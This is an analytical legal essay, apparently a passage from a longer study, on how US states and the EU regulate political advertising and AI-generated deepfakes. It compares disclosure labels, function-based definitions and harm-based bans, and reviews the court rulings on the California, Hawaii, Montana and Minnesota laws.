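The case for treating the label as a disclaimer starts with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Citizens United* that disclosure helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". A voter who knows that nobody filmed Senator Lee speaking the quote can weigh the message better, arguably much better, than one who knows only that a group with a pleasant name paid for it. The sponsor can also comply without guessing, because it knows whether it used AI. California's AB 2355 requires eight words, far fewer than the donor list in San Francisco. As with a sponsor disclaimer, the ad still runs, and the sponsor can spend as much on it as before.

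The argument against AI labels is that every ruling in favor of disclaimers has concerned who is speaking or paying, whereas an AI label makes the sponsor comment on the message itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. Although the figure was accurate, the state was dictating the content of the appeal and could have published the information itself. An AI label can similarly encourage viewers to distrust an ad before they consider its argument. The New York University experiment gives this some support, since the label lowered viewers' opinion of the attacker without changing their opinion of the target.

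In *Riley* the Court also remarked that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. An AI label could resemble either that disclosure or the one the Court struck down, probably depending on its wording and on which ads must carry it. "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" describes how the ad was made, whatever its politics, and is fairly close to "I am a professional fundraiser". Michigan's label, which says that the video was "manipulated" and shows things that never happened, is closer to an accusation. To comply with a law that covers only deceptive content, a sponsor also has to accept the state's view that its ad is deceptive. But a label limited to deceptive content is more useful to voters, since a notice about an AI-generated handshake protects nobody. Neutral wording makes a label easier to classify as a disclaimer,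 but harder to justify by the harm it prevents.

The experiments can also help either side. To show that labels inform voters, a state needs evidence that viewers react to them, but the sponsor can cite the same reaction as evidence of a burden. If viewers mostly fail to notice a label, both the burden and the benefit are trivial.

A September 2026 ruling on an unusual Montana law is the best recent evidence of how a judge might see an AI labeling law. The 2025 statute required a disclaimer on AI content about a candidate or party in the 60 days before an election if the sponsor meant to damage their reputation or deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee had mailed voters AI images of lawmakers. One showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a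 gas pump, to criticize support for a higher gas tax, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel and the committee.

The state's campaign regulator stated under oath that he received three complaints about Bartel and the committee in April and May (Gallus, 2026, *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*). In August, as the hearing approached, he accepted that the mailers were protected satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters still ruled on September 16 that the statute probably violates the First Amendment. She found that the plaintiffs had good reason to fear enforcement (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad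 law*).

Her order protects only Bartel and his committee, so the law still binds everyone else in Montana. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), a column on a conservative site, gives viewpoint discrimination as her concern. That would be a natural objection to this statute, because a flattering AI image of a candidate needed no label unless it deceived voters, while an unflattering one could need a label just because its maker meant to hurt the candidate. A label for all realistic AI content, whether praise or attack, would not have this defect. The ruling therefore leaves open how a neutral label would be classified.

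Courts have not fully tested Minnesota's ban either. In February 2026 a federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing it for a reason unrelated to the ban's constitutionality. The legislator who sued had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

### The drafter's dilemma

Anyone drafting an AI ad law seems to face a trap.

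1. A narrow category is easier to defend in court because it covers less speech.
2. A narrow category is easier for sponsors to leave.
3. A broad category is harder to leave.
4. A broad category is more likely to be overbroad.
5. Exemptions that trim a broad category, for broadcasters or satire, favor some speakers or leave out speech that does the same harm.

If all five hold, any rule that courts uphold will be easy to avoid.

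A law that sorts speech into narrow categories can fail First Amendment review for that reason. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's sign code that set different limits for different kinds of signs. A church's signs with directions to its services could be no larger than six square feet and could stay up for only about half a day. Political signs could be much larger and could go up 60 days before a primary. Ideological signs could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. The Court held that sorting signs by subject triggers strict scrutiny, and that the town could not defend the limits as a way to reduce clutter while allowing so many bigger signs.

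Maryland made a related mistake. It justified its law as a defense against foreign interference, but the law covered neither the unpaid posts that Russian operatives mostly used nor most of their paid ads, which stirred up anger about race or guns without mentioning a candidate. The state argued that it could do no more because regulating unpaid speech might be unconstitutional. The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument, which makes it harder for other legislatures to excuse a gap by citing the First Amendment.

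Courts do tolerate gaps, however. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), decided in the same term as *Reed*, the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. The rule still let their committees ask, and let the candidates write thank-you notes to donors. The challenger argued that these gaps defeated the rule's purpose. Five justices disagreed, even under strict scrutiny. They reasoned that a personal request from a judge does the most damage to public confidence, and that the rule applied to all candidates regardless of their views. They also wrote that a state need not address every part of a problem at once.

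Together, the two decisions suggest asking whether the speech a law leaves out does less of the harm the state is worried about, and whether the law's choice of what to cover favors a point of view. Some common features of AI laws do better on that test than others.

| What the rule leaves out | Example | Best reason for leaving it out | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes released early | California's AB 502, 30-day window | The candidate has time to rebut them | Fairly well |
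| Obvious satire | Most states | Nobody is deceived | Well, if officials can recognize satire |
| Sponsors that aren't committees | AB 2355 | Committees buy more ads and already file reports | Moderately, since a nonprofit's fake deceives equally well |
| Audio | Texas | Video may be more convincing | Badly, since a cloned voice can fool a listener |
| Flattering fakes | Montana, unless they deceive | Attacks hurt candidates more | Badly, since the line follows viewpoint |

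The fifth step also overstates the problem with exemptions. Federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, so exempting broadcasters spares them a duty they might be unable to perform. *McManus* supports placing the duty on whoever buys the ad. An exemption for satire raises a different problem, because a speaker it protects can still spend months under investigation. The Montana complaints were still pending more than three months after the regulator received them, and he gave way only when a judge was about to hear the case.

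The second step is wrong about one important kind of narrow rule, the realism test, because a sponsor can't escape it without making the fake less realistic. The step holds better for rules that cover only certain wording or speakers.

The 2002 electioneering category is a direct test of the fourth step. The Supreme Court struck down the ban attached to it but upheld the disclaimers and reports for every ad it covered, so a category too broad for a ban was still acceptable for disclosure. The dilemma is therefore most severe for bans and least severe for reports.

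Courts could treat AI labels anywhere in between. If they group labels with sponsor disclaimers, a state could safely extend a rule like AB 2355 to any group that spends more than a set amount on ads naming a candidate, which would cover the nonprofit in ad B. The state could also require sponsors to report AI use in their campaign finance filings, though few voters would read them. If courts treat labels as compelled messages, the state would need a compelling reason even for a rule that covers only committees.

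The unpaid supporter in ad D is hard to regulate under either classification. A spending threshold would exempt the supporter, so the campaign could wait for supporters to post useful fakes. Without a threshold, the law would cover private people who spend almost nothing to speak for themselves, as McIntyre did with her leaflets. An AI label would be less intrusive than Ohio's rule because it wouldn't reveal the supporter's name, but a person posting from a phone is much less likely than a campaign to have a lawyer who knows the label is required.

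## Rules based on what a message does

In 1996, changing one line took the ad against Bill Yellowtail outside the federal spending rules. A function-based rule would instead depend on how a reasonable person would read the whole message, so the change would have made no difference if viewers still understood the ad as a call to vote against him.

Under a rule based on what a message does, a clumsy ad that persuades nobody can still be an appeal to vote, while a news report that ruins a candidate may not be one. Officials do not need to find out what the sponsor wanted, as they would under a rule about intent. Nor do they need to find out whether the ad changed any votes, as they would under a rule about actual effects, which no sponsor can know before the ad airs.

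### Four versions of the test

Harvey Furgatch's newspaper ad, which ran a week before the 1980 election, did not mention voting. It accused President Carter of degrading his office and trying to buy cities and industries with public money, and it warned of "four more years of incoherencies, ineptness and illusion". Furgatch argued that the ad's line "Don't let him do it" was a warning about Carter's campaign tactics, and that an ad whose meaning people could debate could not be express advocacy. The trial judge dismissed the case.

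In *Federal Election Commission v. Harvey Furgatch* (1987), the Ninth Circuit thought the question was very close but reversed. It said an ad is express advocacy if, "when read as a whole, and with limited reference to external events", reasonable people could take it only as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The message must have only one plausible meaning and must urge action rather than just inform. The action must clearly be a vote, so an ad does not qualify if reasonable people could think it called for something else. Furgatch's ad qualified because voting against Carter was almost the only way readers could stop him that week.

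The judges said that Furgatch's intentions could not determine whether the law covered his message, and that outside events could clarify his words but not replace them. They wanted to keep electoral speech from escaping the law "either fortuitously or by design", that is, through accidental gaps in coverage or deliberate avoidance.

In 1995 the FEC wrote a similar standard into its regulations, at 11 CFR 100.22(b). It covers an ad that a reasonable person could take only as advocating a candidate's election or defeat, again with limited reference to outside events such as how close the election is. Federal appeals courts in Boston and Richmond ruled against this standard in 1996 and 2001. After the Supreme Court's 2007 decision on Wisconsin Right to Life's ads, the Richmond court upheld the standard in 2012, as did a court in Denver in 2013.

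The 2007 test is nearly identical to the Ninth Circuit's but was narrower in scope. It determined which broadcasts in the pre-election window a spending ban could cover, while the two older tests define express advocacy at any time and in any medium.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) goes further than all three in its definition of political advertising. A message from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or commercial. This is a formal category based on the speaker. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence the outcome of an election or referendum", voting behavior, or a legislative or regulatory process.

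| Version | Core wording | Facts outside the message | If there are two reasonable readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, 1987 | "susceptible of no other reasonable interpretation but as an exhortation to vote" | Limited | Not covered |
| FEC regulation, 1995 | A reasonable person could only see advocacy of a candidate's election or defeat | Limited, including the nearness of the election | Not covered |
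| Supreme Court, 2007 | "susceptible of no reasonable interpretation other than as an appeal to vote" | Basic background only | Not covered |
| European Union, 2024 | "liable and designed to influence" votes or lawmaking | Sponsor, timing, audience, means and objective | Officials weigh all the features |

The regulation requires the design to be evident from the message and its circumstances, although "designed" sounds like a test of intent. Officials also can't infer a political link from impact alone. In its final guidelines, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a message that goes viral. It describes the approach as functional.

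### The case for function

The argument for rules of this kind has four steps.

1. A formal rule tells sponsors in advance where the line is.
2. A sponsor with a good lawyer can stay just outside the line at little cost.
3. A standard has no such line, because a judge or agency works out what it requires after the fact. A change that leaves an ad's meaning alone also leaves its legal status alone.
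4. A sponsor can therefore escape a standard only by giving up the appeal to vote.

The contrast between rules and standards comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of whether to decide what the law requires before or after people act. Rules take more work to write because officials must settle the answers in advance, while standards take more work to follow and enforce because people must predict the answers and judges must decide case by case. Rules are therefore more efficient when the same conduct happens often. By this reasoning, election ads are common enough to favor rules, unless sponsors respond to a rule by redesigning their ads.

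In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach argued that standards, including anti-avoidance rules that let officials disregard a contrived transaction, can keep tax law simpler. Tax rules usually handle common transactions sensibly and some rare ones badly, because detailed provisions for rare transactions aren't worth the trouble of writing. Tax planners look for the rare transactions that the rules get wrong and sell them widely. Lawmakers then add more rules, planners find more gaps, and the code grows more complicated.

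Campaign finance followed a similar course. Sponsors took advantage of the eight-phrase test from *Buckley*, which misclassified some ads, and Congress responded in 2002 by adding a second, more elaborate category.

The EU regulation includes an anti-avoidance clause much like those in tax law. If an "artificial commercial or contractual construction" might defeat the transparency duties, the duties apply to whoever actually provides the advertising service. Such a clause would have suited the 1996 case, in which Triad managed the advertising of a nonprofit that had no offices or employees.

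Uncertainty that usefully discourages aggressive tax planning can be a serious defect in a law about political ads. A taxpayer who pays too much out of caution loses some money, which the government can spend, but when a speaker keeps quiet out of caution, listeners lose the speech as well.

The third step also fails for the American tests, even though they do draw a line. An ad escapes them if it has a second reasonable reading, and a sponsor can often supply one easily. *Regulating Electioneering* (Moramarco 1998) reprints a 1996 ad that said Congressman Ganske had voted "12 out of 12 times" to weaken environmental protections, then asked viewers to call him and tell him to protect the environment. Moramarco thought voters could not have told it apart from an opponent's ad. That may be true, but a reasonable person could also read it as a request to call a congressman about pollution, so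 it would probably escape all three American tests.

The Yellowtail ad is a more awkward example for supporters of function-based rules. Montana is in the Ninth Circuit, so the *Furgatch* standard was already precedent there when the ad aired, and the FEC had adopted its own version the year before. Yet its lawyers relied on coordination instead.

The American tests are still harder for sponsors to evade than a list of phrases, because an ad escapes them only if it can reasonably be read as something other than an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court found that the film about Hillary Clinton could only reasonably be read as an appeal to vote against her, although its makers called it a historical documentary. To be safe, a sponsor has to tie its attack to a real policy question, as the ad against Yellowtail arguably did by mentioning his vote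 on child support enforcement.

A sponsor cannot escape the EU definition by insisting that an ad is about a bill and not an election, because the definition also covers attempts to influence lawmaking. But it does this only by covering issue advocacy, which American courts have tried to keep out of such laws.

### Vagueness, caution and deadlock

*Buckley* rejected tests that depend on how listeners understand a speaker. The American function-based tests partly answer that concern by giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt. But in a 2007 concurrence that two other justices joined, Justice Scalia argued that any test tied to how a court or the public perceives an ad was too vague. The other justices' disagreement over "Wedding" gave him some support, as did *Furgatch*, in which a trial judge and an appeals court read the same newspaper ad in opposite ways.

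Officials can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples and checklists, but these turn the standard back into something like a rule. After the 2007 decision, the FEC wrote regulations that the Supreme Court later described as a two-part, 11-factor balancing test. The EU regulation lists seven features to consider, and the Commission's guidelines run to 36 pages with numbered examples. Under the guidelines, a series of videos urging people to vote counts as political advertising even if it favors nobody, but a company's ads for phone plans during a parliamentary debate on telecommunications do not. Sponsors can copy the non-political examples, for instance by presenting an ad as public education.

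The European Commission also changed the guidelines noticeably before adopting them. In the draft, *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a main question was whether the sponsor was "an organisation with a political agenda". That description fits many charities, and in the final guidelines the question is instead whether the sponsor is a political actor or affiliated with one. The Commission also dropped a question about whether the message relied on emotional appeals. However, it widened the coverage of ads about legislation. Under the draft, an ad had to concern an existing legislative process, while the final version also covers campaigns to start one, such as an association's campaign for tighter limits on advertising certain foods.

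A group that planned its ads from the draft could therefore have wrongly judged them to be covered or not covered, though the regulation's text had not changed. Simon warned in *We Need More Clarity on the Definition of Political Advertisement*, published by the civil liberties network Liberties, that the vague definition could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussions. EASA (2026), an alliance of European advertising standards bodies, also doubted that working through the listed features would do much to demonstrate the "clear and substantial link" to politics that the regulation requires.

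In the United States, a standard that calls for judgment also depends on a regulator designed to be evenly divided. No party may hold more than three of the FEC's seats, and the agency needs four votes to act. In 2012 a Wyoming group called Free Speech asked the FEC whether some ads it planned to run counted as express advocacy. The commissioners agreed about some of the ads but could not reach four votes on others, so the group got no answer on those. The federal appeals court in Denver still upheld the FEC's regulation defining express advocacy.

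The FEC also fell short of four votes on related questions in the cases of Citizens for Reform and Americans for Job Security. Commissioners can disagree about these questions in good faith, but partisan commissioners can also pass off partisan votes as good-faith disagreement. Commissioners have much less room to disagree about whether an ad ran 59 or 61 days before an election.

A function-based rule can still do harm when the regulator is deadlocked. A bold sponsor can treat deadlock as permission, since *p*, the probability of punishment, falls when the regulator can't act. A cautious nonprofit may drop its ad because it still fears that a complaint will lead to an investigation.

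### The EU regulation and the platforms' withdrawal

The EU regulation is the largest recent test of a functional definition. Lawmakers adopted it in March 2024, and it has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission. Sponsors must declare whether an ad is political and are responsible for that declaration. Publishers must label political ads with the name of the sponsor and of anyone who ultimately controls it. They must also disclose in a notice how much was spent and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. Online advertisers can use personal data to target political ads only if they collected it from the person concerned and obtained explicit consent.

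Google and Meta responded by leaving the market. Google announced its decision in November 2024. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote for Google that the definition could cover such a wide range of issues that the ads would be "difficult to reliably identify at scale". She also cited a lack of reliable data on local elections across 27 countries.

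Meta announced the ban on July 25, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Meta bans political advertising on its platforms*. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta complained of "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". It stopped delivering the ads on October 6, four days before the regulation applied in full.

Google and Meta gave different reasons for withdrawing, so the withdrawal does not prove that a functional definition is unworkable. Google blamed the definition. Meta focused on the limits on targeting, as *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by the political ad monitoring group Who Targets Me, also observes. Meta had used its own broad category, which included social issues, since 2018, so breadth alone was evidently manageable for the company.

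Google's objection about scale is also weaker than it sounds. The regulation relies mainly on sponsors to identify political ads, requires publishers to question declarations only when they are "manifestly erroneous", and imposes no general duty to monitor. A company that refuses political ads still has to recognize them to enforce its ban.

Platforms had stopped carrying political ads in some countries before. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) recounts that Twitter responded to new French rules in 2019 by banning campaign and issue ads there. Google briefly stopped accepting ads in France about any "debate of general interest". Kroeber-Riel lists Canada and Brazil as other examples. The Fourth Circuit had seen the same weakness in Maryland's law, since a company that merely carries political ads can escape the rules by refusing them.

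Nobody appears to have published a count of paid political messages in the EU before and after October 2025, so the predictions can't be checked against measured results. One of the regulation's stated objectives is a properly functioning market for political advertising, and by that standard the withdrawal looks more like a failure than a success. Some people will still count it as a success because it removed a large source of targeted political ads. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* describes the law as an attempt to replace voluntary disclosure with a legal requirement. That requirement does little on a platform that carries no political ads, and voters there have also lost the voluntary disclosures that used to come with them.

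The charge of overreach also has some merit. CIVICUS Lens' *A regulation designed to make politics more transparent* argues that a broad definition combined with Meta's ban threatens to silence legitimate civil society groups. Meta is partly to blame because it banned more than the regulation covers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a campaign that only promotes disease prevention is not political advertising, but health is one of the subjects in Meta's social issues category. Meta could therefore refuse to run a nonprofit's ad that is lawful and outside the regulation.

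The withdrawal also makes unpaid posts more important. Meta still lets politicians post freely, and the regulation requires very little of them when they do. According to the guidelines, a party that hires a public relations firm to make a political ad and then posts it on its own account, without paying for publication, needs no label or transparency notice. The ad still meets the regulation's functional definition of political advertising, but the labeling duty also depends on a formal condition, a paid publishing service, so a sponsor can avoid the label without changing the message. A well-known party with many followers loses much less by moving to unpaid posts than a new party does.

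It is harder to get around the EU rules than the FEC's by paying influencers. The EU regulation covers a post if someone pays the person who makes it, and Google has banned paid political promotions on YouTube in the EU.

### The six test ads

In the EU column, Senator Lee is assumed to sit in the parliament of a member state, and the sponsors to have found a broadcaster or website that still accepts political ads. In the 2007 column, she is assumed to sit in the US Senate. The 2007 test governed only corporate and union broadcasts inside the pre-election window, so it would have applied to only one of the six ads, ad B. The other entries in that column show how the test's wording would apply in a law without those limits.

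| Ad | 2007 test | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| A: the opponent's campaign airs the fake video, ending "Vote against Lee" | Met | Covered, because a candidate's campaign is the sponsor |
| B: a nonprofit airs it 20 days before the vote, ending "Call Senator Lee" | Depends on the quote | Probably covered |
| C: the nonprofit airs it 100 days before | Outside the 60-day window. On wording alone, depends on the quote | Probably covered if the quote concerns the election or a bill |
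| D: an unpaid supporter posts it and the campaign reposts it | Disputable, since the video makes no request | Supporter not covered. The repost is covered but needs no label |
| E: a satirist's exaggerated version | Probably not met | Not covered if it is an unpaid personal opinion |
| F: the campaign splices genuine recordings | Same as an AI version with the same ending | Covered |

Judges would disagree most about ad B. If the invented quote is a promise to close rural hospitals, viewers could reasonably call Lee to object, and the nonprofit should win under the 2007 test. If the quote is an insult to voters, callers could ask only for an apology. One judge might find that a reasonable request, while another might see only an attack on her character shortly before an election. The EU definition covers the hospital version whether the sponsor was aiming at the election or at health legislation.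 It probably covers the insult too, because of its timing and target.

Ad C runs outside the 60-day window, so any real dispute about it would arise in Europe. The ad is an insult that airs 100 days before a vote and isn't meant to influence a bill, and officials would have to decide whether its link to the election is clear and substantial. For ad D, they would have to decide whether the supporter was speaking personally. The regulation lets them consider whether someone is generally active in campaigning, which could count against an unpaid but committed volunteer.

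Both tests treat ad F like ad A, so a campaign gains nothing by switching from AI to ordinary editing. But neither test depends on whether Lee spoke the words. The EU label would show viewers who paid for the ad, but not that the quote is invented. Under the 2007 test, the fabrication could even help the nonprofit in ad B. Because the sponsor's intent doesn't count under that test, a made-up promise to close hospitals gives viewers as good a reason to call Lee as a real one would.

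## Rules based on deception and harm

A function-based rule treats a fake video of Senator Lee the same as a genuine one. An effects-based rule can treat them differently, because it depends on whether a message deceives people or causes or risks a harm the rule specifies. Most state AI laws already test for deception through their realism requirements. In 2024, California and Hawaii added a test of harm, and federal courts have since held both laws unconstitutional.

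In theory, these rules are much harder to avoid than rules based on a date window or a list of phrases, because a convincing fake does much the same damage whoever airs it and whenever it runs. The weak point is premise 5, which assumes that legislatures can write such a rule constitutionally and that officials can apply it predictably.

### Three versions of the harm test

An actual-harm rule applies only if someone can show that the harm happened. Fraud, for example, requires that the victim relied on a lie and lost something as a result. Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, mostly requires proof of harm too, although courts sometimes presume the damage.

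A rule based on likely harm, such as the one in California's AB 2839, requires predicting how a fake will affect a candidate's reputation or chances of winning.

Under a reckless-risk rule, liability depends on the danger the speaker chose to ignore. Hawaii's Act 191 covered people who spread deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted.

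Suppose a volunteer posts a convincing fake video of Lee, and only 40 people see it, none of them in her state. Lee could not show actual harm to her campaign, and a judge might find that such an obscure post was never likely to harm it. But a reckless-risk rule could still apply if the volunteer knew the video might spread and posted it anyway.

A rule that requires actual harm protects speakers most, but it rarely helps before election day, and nobody can determine afterward which votes a video changed. The other two rules let officials act in time, but only by allowing them to rely on guesses.

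### Harm tests attached to categories

Neither state relied on harm alone. AB 2839 also applied only to listed subjects and within set dates, and its harm test varied with the subject. The test was harm to the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects for fakes of candidates, and harm to confidence in the election result for fakes of elections officials or voting machines.

Act 191's text appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law covered media that met four conditions:

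- It was an "advertisement".
- It showed a person saying or doing something that the person never said or did.
- It would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe the depiction.
- Somebody made it with AI or other "digital technology".

The law applied from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year through the general election, which in 2026 would have been nine months. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor. A sponsor could avoid liability by adding a notice that the media was manipulated and showed things that did not occur. On a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. If the sponsor had altered existing footage, the ad also had to direct viewers to the original.

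Hawaii's law defined "advertisement" as any communication, apart from bumper stickers and similar items, that identified a candidate or ballot question and supported or opposed it. The definition did not mention payment. Hawaii's lawyers asked the court to read it as covering only ads that were plainly appeals to vote, which would have made it the function-based test from *Wisconsin Right to Life*. The judge refused because the wording was clear and the Ninth Circuit had already declined to narrow the same definition. The state's lawyer conceded that the law could apply to a private message that one person saw.

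The category therefore did little to limit the law, yet it still left a loophole. Act 191 would not cover a fake video of an elections official announcing that thousands of ballots were missing if the video didn't take a side on a candidate or ballot question. Such a video is arguably a worse deception than many the law covered.

### What courts had already decided about political lies

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law against such claims, which the Supreme Court struck down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four of the six rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a more lenient standard but noted that laws against lying usually require proof of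 a specific harm. He also thought that political lies are more likely than other lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting someone for one could itself change an election.

Two federal appeals courts then applied strict scrutiny to state laws against campaign lies. Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false campaign material about a ballot question. Groups that opposed school-funding referendums sued, and in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) the Eighth Circuit struck the provision down. The court thought opponents could answer false claims themselves. It also worried that anyone could start a legal proceeding by filing a complaint, which gave political rivals a way to harass each other.

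The second case began in 2010, when the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List planned billboards accusing Representative Steve Driehaus of Ohio of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The accusation referred to his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and the billboard company declined to run the ads. The Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's law in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). The court objected that the commission had no way to screen out frivolous complaints and might not rule until after the election. The law also covered trivial falsehoods and applied to companies that merely carried an ad.

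A deepfake law has one advantage over these statutes, because whether Senator Lee spoke a sentence on camera is a plain question of fact. Officials who rule on whether the Affordable Care Act funds abortion are taking a side in what is partly a policy dispute. But this advantage doesn't answer the other objections, about harassing complaints, slow rulings and the ability to reply, and courts raised several of them again when they reviewed the AI laws.

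### Why the defamation and fraud exceptions did not help

The plaintiffs in both cases make political jokes. The California plaintiffs were the satirical news site The Babylon Bee, the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, and Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody that Elon Musk shared. They sued the state's attorney general and secretary of state. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled for the plaintiffs on August 29, 2025, in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

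In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, decided on January 30, 2026, The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who has about 7,500 Facebook followers, sued Hawaii officials. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign that reads "Free speech is cancelled". She said she would not post them with the required notice, nor risk liability by posting them without it.

Both courts applied strict scrutiny and accepted that a state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. California compared its law, AB 2839, to the law of defamation and fraud, which are traditional exceptions to the First Amendment. Mendez rejected the comparison. Defamation law provides a remedy for harm to a reputation, while AB 2839 applied to harm that was only likely and covered even vague harms, such as harm to "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that someone relied on the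 lie and was injured. An intent to deceive voters was not enough, because *Alvarez* protects even some deliberate lies.

He found the biggest difference in who could sue. Only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive video sue, even against a person who had only republished it. The Hawaii court reached the same conclusion about Act 191, which required only a "risk" of harm.

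The point about who can sue is the strongest of these. A law that lets any annoyed viewer sue a satirist invites abuse, and a legislature loses little by limiting that right to the person depicted. The point about timing is harder on the states, because a rule meant to stop a deception before people vote has to rely on a forecast, and both opinions leave very little room for one.

### The harm wording

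Mendez also found that the harm test made AB 2839 viewpoint-discriminatory. The law prohibited fakes that hurt a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, but not fakes that made a candidate look heroic or increased that confidence.

Hawaii's wording was less one-sided because it also covered fakes that changed how people voted, in either direction. The court agreed that the law did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face, but expected it to do so in practice because nobody sues over a fake that wins them votes. The wider wording also did little to narrow the law, since most political speech is meant to change how people vote.

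Both courts also found the harm wording too vague. Mendez imagined an AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders and amnesty. It might please the candidate's base and offend everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate depends on who is watching. At oral argument, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that had started the case. This hurts the state's position, since speakers can hardly be expected to know what the law covers if the state's own lawyer doesn't.

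The court in Hawaii objected that speakers would have to judge the risk themselves before acting, and that officials could then judge it differently based on their own biases.

### Satire, exemptions and the required notice

The states argued that satire was safe because no reasonable person would take it as real. Neither court accepted this. California had said earlier in the case that a voter could have believed the Harris parody, and people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for news. Act 191 did not exempt satire, and AB 2839 exempted it only if it carried a notice saying that it was manipulated.

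Both courts treated the notice as compelled speech and applied strict scrutiny to it too. California's notice had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke", a line the Hawaii court quoted. California offered to drop the size requirement, but the law would then have required a label on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive. Mendez found this underinclusive because the state had shown no special interest in labeling jokes.

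The exemptions for other speakers also counted against the laws. AB 2839 let broadcasters run deceptive media with a notice and let candidates do so when the media depicted themselves. Act 191 exempted most online services, and broadcasters that had not helped to make the media. Both courts called this discrimination between speakers. There is a decent practical reason to treat companies that only carry other people's ads more leniently, but it did not save either law under strict scrutiny.

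### The alternatives the courts preferred

Both laws failed mainly because the states had not shown that they needed them. Each court listed things a state could do instead:

- enforce existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright
- answer false claims with accurate ones, or support fact-checking
- teach voters to recognize deepfakes
- let only the candidates whom a falsehood actually harmed sue

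Mendez also suggested two narrower bans that might be constitutional. One would cover false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. The other would cover provably false statements about when, where or how to vote. The Hawaii court noted that the state already had a law of the second kind, which also covers false reports that a candidate has withdrawn. Hawaii's lawyers offered no evidence that the existing law was inadequate. They had also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was defamatory anyway, which made the new law look less necessary.

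The courts' reliance on counterspeech is the least convincing part of the opinions. The states' expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' experts replied that crowdsourced fact-checking works at scale, and in California they pointed to X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok. The states lost on this mixed evidence because strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that the alternatives would fail. Neither opinion explains how a correction would reach somebody who hears a fake message by phone two days before an election.

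The states could improve their legislative records, though. The Hawaii court saw no sign that the legislature had considered any alternative before it passed Act 191, and no example of a deepfake that had affected an election.

California's 2026 replacement, AB 502, answers some of these objections, including those about who can sue and about labeling satire. Its test is whether a fake is material to voters' decisions, so a flattering fake can count. But judging materiality still means predicting how a fake will affect voters, and the test doesn't require the reliance and injury that fraud does.

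### Appeals and the unresolved Minnesota cases

Mendez barred California from enforcing AB 2839 only against the three plaintiffs, while the Hawaii order bars the officials who were sued from enforcing Act 191 at all. Hawaii is not known to have appealed.

California appealed on September 19, 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' page on *Kohls v. Bonta*. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered in March. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports the plaintiffs. Their answer, as their lawyers summarize it, is about AB 2655, the companion law on platforms, which was struck down under Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services. The appeals court may therefore not rule on the harm test.

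Minnesota's ban depends on realism and intent and has no harm test of this kind. Kohls challenged it too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's post of the Harris parody. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled against Franson because she had delayed seeking an injunction, but it also interpreted the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. The judges concluded that Kohls's video was not a deepfake under the statute because he had labeled it "PARODY", so he had no standing to sue. Franson's post had no label and was arguably illegal.

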